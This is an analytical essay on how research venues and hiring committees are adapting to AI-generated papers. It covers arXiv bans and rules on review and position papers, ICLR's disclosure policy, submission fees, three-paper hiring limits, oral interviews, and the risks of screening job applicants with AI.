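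The NeurIPS chairs answer the quality argument by saying that someone has to read a paper to judge it, and that generated text shifts the work of checking onto reviewers. This argument is strong when there are thousands of submissions and too few reviewers, but weaker when an editor can see from the first page that a paper is bad. TMLR has moved towards judging quality. In August it announced that its acceptance criteria would put more emphasis on clear writing, and its editors said that papers written almost entirely by current AI systems would probably not meet them. That rule doesn't penalize a clear AI-edited paper, even if a detector flags it. But a better model could eventually write a clear paper for someone who doesn't understand the paper's content.

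Reviewers who have signed the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* also decline papers because of their prose, but don't see this as a lasting solution. They want venues to find better ways to confirm that authors stand behind a paper before sending it out for review.

### Penalties for mistakes that anyone can check

ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose their use of language models and threatened to desk reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. It used detectors only to flag papers, which area chairs then checked. The organisers acted only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, which ICLR treats as violations of its code of ethics whether or not the authors used AI.

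This rule is much safer for honest authors, because they can check and dispute a claim that a reference is invented. Some cases are still borderline, such as an entry in GPTZero's list of suspect references that gives a real paper's title with the wrong authors and page numbers. Either a language model or a careless person could have made that mistake. The rule also catches only careless people. Software can now check a reference list in minutes, so an author can remove invented references without improving the research. Readers still benefit modestly, because the references they get are real.

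arXiv has adopted a tougher penalty for the same kind of evidence. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who heads its computer science section, announced that if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that its authors didn't check a language model's output, arXiv will ban all of them for a year. 机器之心 gives invented references and leftover remarks from a chatbot as examples. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept the authors' papers before arXiv will post them.

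An arXiv ban could seriously harm a machine learning researcher, since most people in the field share their work there. The risk may persuade co-authors to read a paper before putting their names on it, but a student who wrote one section could also be banned for a year because of a reference a colleague added. Critics cited by BestHub asked what would happen to someone whose name was added without permission. One proposed listing authors only after they have accepted an invitation and had a chance to read the manuscript. That seems a sensible precaution for any venue that punishes every author on a paper.

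arXiv's other rule targets types of paper that are particularly easy to generate. Its computer science section now rejects review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that arXiv was receiving a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated, and that many reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv describes this as enforcing an existing policy, since it had never officially accepted these types of paper and moderators had made exceptions.

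*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) had also called for stricter standards for surveys, partly because people might post hasty ones to collect citations. arXiv's rule requiring peer review first should make that harder. But honest authors must now wait months to post a survey or position paper there, and filtering moves from arXiv's moderators to conference reviewers. The number of papers in the NeurIPS position track rose by about 80% between 2025 and 2026. arXiv's rule may have contributed by giving people who write position papers a new reason to seek an acceptance, though nobody appears to have tested this.

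### Fees and venues that don't exist yet

Charging for each submission would make it expensive to submit many papers. At $100 a paper, the researcher with three careful papers would pay $300, and the one with thirty generated papers would pay $3,000. Since the careful papers each have a 40% chance of acceptance and the generated ones 8%, the first researcher would pay $250 per expected acceptance and the second $1,250.

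However, a student without a grant may find a $100 fee harder to pay than a wealthy laboratory would find a $3,000 one. A fee may also fail to deter people who badly want a publication. Algoverse's customers, for example, pay $3,325 for its research programme. TMLR charges nothing, and none of the conferences described here has adopted a fee to discourage generated papers.

Raffel suggests charging a modest fee at a new journal where AI systems would review every paper and decide within minutes. The fee would cover the review and stop agents from flooding the journal with submissions. Raffel thinks acceptance there could show that a paper meets the most basic requirements, and that the journal might draw generated papers away from established conferences. It would draw them away only if authors wanted to publish there. Someone trying to impress a hiring committee would still prefer NeurIPS,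 unless the conferences could recognise generated papers and refused them.

Raffel's other proposals are a journal that accepts only handwritten submissions and a conference that accepts no submissions at all. The first is largely a joke about making people do some work, and Raffel admits that someone could copy out an agent's paper by hand. At the second, a committee would nominate and invite researchers whose work from the past year or so had proved influential and useful. Submitting thirty papers would therefore gain an author nothing. But committee members can nominate only people whose work they have noticed, so an unknown researcher with an excellent paper might wait a long time for an invitation.

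## Can committees judge researchers without counting papers?

A group of theoretical computer science faculty has asked departments to put quality over quantity when they hire. Fortnow quotes the group's statement, which responds to a report by a working group at the Simons Institute, a research centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. The faculty recommend that committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to examine how well candidates understand those works, "more than was done normally until now", for example through a more mathematical interview or a "chalk talk", in which a candidate explains the work at a blackboard.

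Under the cut-off date, older papers count as better evidence of a person's ability, probably because AI became much better at mathematics in mid-2026. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, describes the change in queueing theory. At a conference in early June, most people seemed to think that AI could not yet solve interesting problems in the field. After two new models came out, Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, had one of them prove a fairly well-known conjecture in a single attempt. A theorem from 2024 is therefore good evidence that its author can prove theorems, while a similar one from autumn 2026 might show only that its author had access to a capable model.

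July 2026 is a less natural dividing line in machine learning, where AI systems were already writing workshop papers in early 2025. The date also favours people who started sooner. Someone who finished a PhD in 2025 with 12 papers can present all 12, which a committee can still count, plus three new ones. A student who began publishing this autumn can present only three. The date has passed, though, so nobody can rush out papers to beat it.

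### Committees that already look at three papers

Sophie Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* (2026), says that European institutions have for years asked applicants to attach three papers they are proud of to a CV and a research statement. The committee reads the papers to judge past work and the statement to estimate the quality of future work. It uses the full publication list only to check that the applicant has enough experience to carry out their plans.

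Huiberts traces the practice to DORA, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment. DORA is best known for opposing the use of journal impact factors to judge individual researchers, but Huiberts thinks a commitment to it also rules out counting papers or going by conference names. In Huiberts's experience on hiring committees, someone always counted papers anyway, until a colleague reminded them of the institution's commitment. This suggests that the declaration helps in an argument, though someone who stops mentioning the count may still have it in mind.

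Some funders have similar limits, according to Huiberts. The German agency DFG and the Dutch agency NWO judge an applicant's record on the few publications they may attach, and the European Research Council considers up to ten. The UK applies the same principle in its national assessment of universities, although that exercise evaluates institutions rather than job candidates. In the United States, the University of Rochester asked for up to three key publications, along with a CV and three letters, in an advertisement for a *Tenure-track Assistant Professor of Computer Science (Artificial Intelligence)*.

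Huiberts admits that the three-paper format is far from universal. Every committee Huiberts sat on used it, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has had stable employment, which shows that a short list can be enough for some people. But researchers who tried the same thing and left the field are unlikely to write blog posts recommending it, so this example doesn't show how often the approach works.

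The argument about incentives is stronger. If only three papers count, a new one helps an applicant only if it is better than their third best. Huiberts points out that it would be foolish to use one of the three places on a weekend project with ChatGPT.

However, an applicant could generate thirty papers and submit the best three. If each paper has an 8% chance of satisfying the hiring committee, as with conference reviewers in the earlier example, the applicant has a 43% chance of finding three that do. If the committee reads carefully enough to cut each paper's chance to 2%, the applicant's chance of finding three also falls to 2%. A three-paper limit removes the reward for having a fourth paper, but the committee still has to read the three carefully.

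*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody should use publication counts in hiring, promotion, grants or rankings, because one researcher with a few AI subscriptions can produce material for several years' worth of papers in a few weeks. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) recommends DORA as an established basis for judging research on its substance.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favours narrative CVs, in which researchers explain why their contributions matter to them personally and professionally, on the grounds that AI can't easily explain this for them. That seems optimistic, since a chatbot can write a moving account of why someone's work matters to them in seconds. AI has already made it easier to write good cover letters on a freelance website, and a narrative CV is more like a cover letter than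 like a research paper.

Huiberts's testimony can't establish whether such rules change who gets hired. A university could test this by giving the same applications to two panels, one that sees full publication lists and one that sees only three papers from each applicant, and comparing their shortlists. A rule that applies only to shortlisted candidates may change little, because in searches like those at Oslo, metrics matter most in choosing the shortlist.

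### Three hundred applicants

Suppose a department receives 300 applications for one post, each with three papers, and one person spends an hour on each paper. A committee of five would need 900 hours in total, or 180 hours each, which is four and a half weeks of full-time work before interviewing anyone. If each paper took three hours, as a conference review is assumed to take, the total would be 2,700 hours.

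Reading even one paper from each applicant takes 300 hours. That may explain why Fortnow, who asked candidates for only one, doubted that it was always read. Huiberts insists that committees do look at the attached papers. Both could be right if committees read shortlisted applicants' papers and only glance at the rest.

The department could instead read in stages. The numbers below are invented, but they give an idea of the cost.

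| Stage | Candidates | Work for each candidate | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim | 300 | 10 minutes on the research statement and abstracts | 50 |
| One paper | 60 | One reader for an hour | 60 |
| The other two papers | 20 | One reader for an hour on each | 40 |
| Interview | 6 | Two hours with three committee members | 36 |

The whole search takes 186 hours, or about 37 for each of the five members. That is about a fifth of the time needed to read everything. The chair could also assign each paper to a reader and ask for a paragraph about it, which would make it harder to skip the reading.

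One reader's opinion is not very reliable. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, only about half of the variation in review scores reflected a view that other reviewers shared. If hiring committees are similar, averaging two readers' scores would raise that share to about two-thirds. Having a second person read all three papers by each of the 20 semi-finalists would take another 60 hours, which seems worth it for an appointment that may last decades.

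The skim is the weak point because it removes 240 people after ten minutes each, and abstracts are among the easiest things for a language model to write. If it keeps seven of the ten best applicants, the other three are lost, however carefully the committee reads later. To check the skim, the committee could pick ten of the 240 at random and read a paper by each. One such check would have only about a 12% chance of finding any of the missing three, but repeating it over several searches would show whether rejected applicants were generally weaker than those who got through.

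Committees will find it hard to avoid using some quick signal at this stage. If a department forbids counting papers but gives members ten minutes per applicant, they may judge applicants by their adviser's name and university instead.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, suggests new application documents, perhaps including explanatory videos. The mathematicians acknowledge that their proposals may add to faculty's burdens for a while. Watching a five-minute video from each of 300 applicants would take 25 hours, and applicants could still read out a chatbot's script, as authors could in STOC's videos. The report also suggests that departments might temporarily accept research statements with no future plans, which would deprive a committee like Huiberts's of its main evidence about future work.

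### Testing what candidates understand

Interviewers can ask questions that a candidate can't prepare for by memorising the paper. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) gives examples for oral examinations of graduate students. After a student states a definition, the examiner asks why it is natural and what goes wrong if one condition is removed. After a proof, the student gives the main idea, says where each assumption is used and considers whether the result can be generalised. The examiner can also ask the student to repair a failed argument. A machine learning committee could ask which experiments failed, or what result would have changed the candidate's mind.

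Pal and Park included an imperfect interview in their model of academic hiring. Applicants who understand their field always pass, while those who don't are caught with probability τ. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 applicants studied deeply and had many papers, 50 had many papers because they used AI, and 30 had few papers and little understanding. Among applicants who have many papers and pass the interview, the share who understand their field is:

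20 ÷ (20 + 50 × (1 − τ))

The share rises from 29% without an interview to 44% if the interview catches half of those who don't understand, and to 67% if it catches 80% of them.

The interview also affects what people do before they apply. For the most talented applicants, who publish many papers either way, deep study is worthwhile if τ times the value of the job is at least the extra effort of studying. If an applicant values the job at 10 and the extra effort is 3 on the same scale, the interview must catch at least 30% of people who don't understand for deep study to be worthwhile.

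The 50 applicants with medium talent, however, would publish few papers if they studied deeply. If the committee requires both a long publication list and a good interview, deep study can never get them hired, so they keep using AI. If the committee hires anyone who passes the interview, however few papers they have, deep study can be worthwhile for them too. Suppose all 50 choose it and the interview catches 80% of people who don't understand their field. Then 56 applicants with few papers pass, including six of the 30 who got lucky, and 50 of the 56 (89%) understand their field.

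Adding an interview to the usual publication requirement may not be enough. The committee also has to be willing to hire someone with few papers, and applicants have to believe it will. Otherwise the model can get stuck in an outcome where nobody studies deeply, so the committee learns nothing from a passed interview and hires nobody.

Real interviews could also fail people who do understand, especially if they are nervous or not fluent in English. Researchers who write in a second language seem to have gained the most from language models, and an interview in fast English could undo some of that gain. Examiners can reduce the problem by letting candidates answer with a graph, different notation or a worked example. They could also give everyone the same opening questions in writing, with time to think, before asking follow-ups.

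*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes relying more on sustained mathematical interaction, including talks, discussion and collaborative work. One poor performance would matter less if the committee had known the candidate for months. But no department can get to know 300 candidates that way, and the ones it already knows will tend to come from well-connected groups.

### Letters and automated readers

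A reader of Fortnow's blog would ignore any recommendation letter that was recognisably AI-written and assume that the recommender didn't think much of the candidate. This is harsh on candidates, who don't choose how their advisers write. A busy or non-native writer may have asked a model to turn honest notes into good English. Phoning recommenders to ask what the candidate contributed to each of the three papers would be more useful. With six finalists, three letters each and 20 minutes a call, that takes six hours.

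Fortnow also raises the possibility of having AI read the applications, as many companies already do for a first pass. Fortnow thinks AI would "certainly do a more thorough job" than faculty with statements, papers and letters, especially for applicants from less familiar universities. It could even interview candidates about their research and their role in it. Fortnow suspects computer science departments would feel queasy about this.

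Committees have some reason to distrust AI reviews. In the conference studies described earlier, AI reviewers were lenient towards weak papers, and authors could sometimes raise their scores by rewording their papers. Leniency matters less when a committee needs only a ranking, but AI scores were also worse than human scores at ranking accepted ICLR papers above rejected ones.

Departments that screen applicants with the same model would also share its mistakes. Suppose someone applies for 20 jobs and has an independent 10% chance of surviving each first cut. They have an 88% chance of surviving at least one. If all 20 departments use the same model and it always gives the same result, the chance is only 10%. A department could limit the harm by using AI only to add people to the list its members chose. The committee might then consider an applicant from an obscure university whom it would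 otherwise have missed, and a mistake by the model would waste an hour of the committee's time.

### When the candidate understands a generated paper

A closer interview can't settle how to judge someone who had an AI system produce a result and then learned it thoroughly. Harlev used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, checked the proof, and spent three weeks refining it with an adviser until they found the idea that made the argument flow naturally. Someone who did that could presumably give an excellent chalk talk.

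In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would give no credit for any part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to indispensable human work, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. By this standard, Harlev's proof itself might earn no credit. Harvard CMSA is more generous. It considers it an important contribution to turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics.

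Guo's rule would be hard to apply because the tools keep improving. A committee might subtract work that no model could have done when the candidate did it. The rule might also discourage people from doing by hand the work that teaches them to judge a machine's output.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) relays the argument that only results should matter. Using a computer in chess is cheating because the game exists to test unaided reasoning, whereas science exists to produce knowledge. But a hiring committee also has to predict a candidate's future work, and past papers help less with that if nobody can separate the candidate's contribution from the machine's. Someone good at directing AI may well remain productive, since the tools will still be available after they are hired. Fortnow worries, though, that committees would be rewarding "good prompting and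 access to the pricier AI models". A candidate whose laboratory paid for the best model could look more talented than one who had to use a free model.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) asks how to evaluate a doctoral student who trained in a laboratory where AI did much of the work, but offers no answer yet. One department may reasonably want someone who can develop theory without AI, while another may want someone who can run a team of agents and notice when they go wrong.

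Harlev urges committees to say in this year's job listings which activities they value, without waiting for the whole field to agree. As long as departments reward whoever solves the most problems first, each applicant has to use AI to publish quickly or risk losing out to someone who does. A student deciding whether to spend three weeks improving a proof needs to know beforehand that a committee will give credit for that work.
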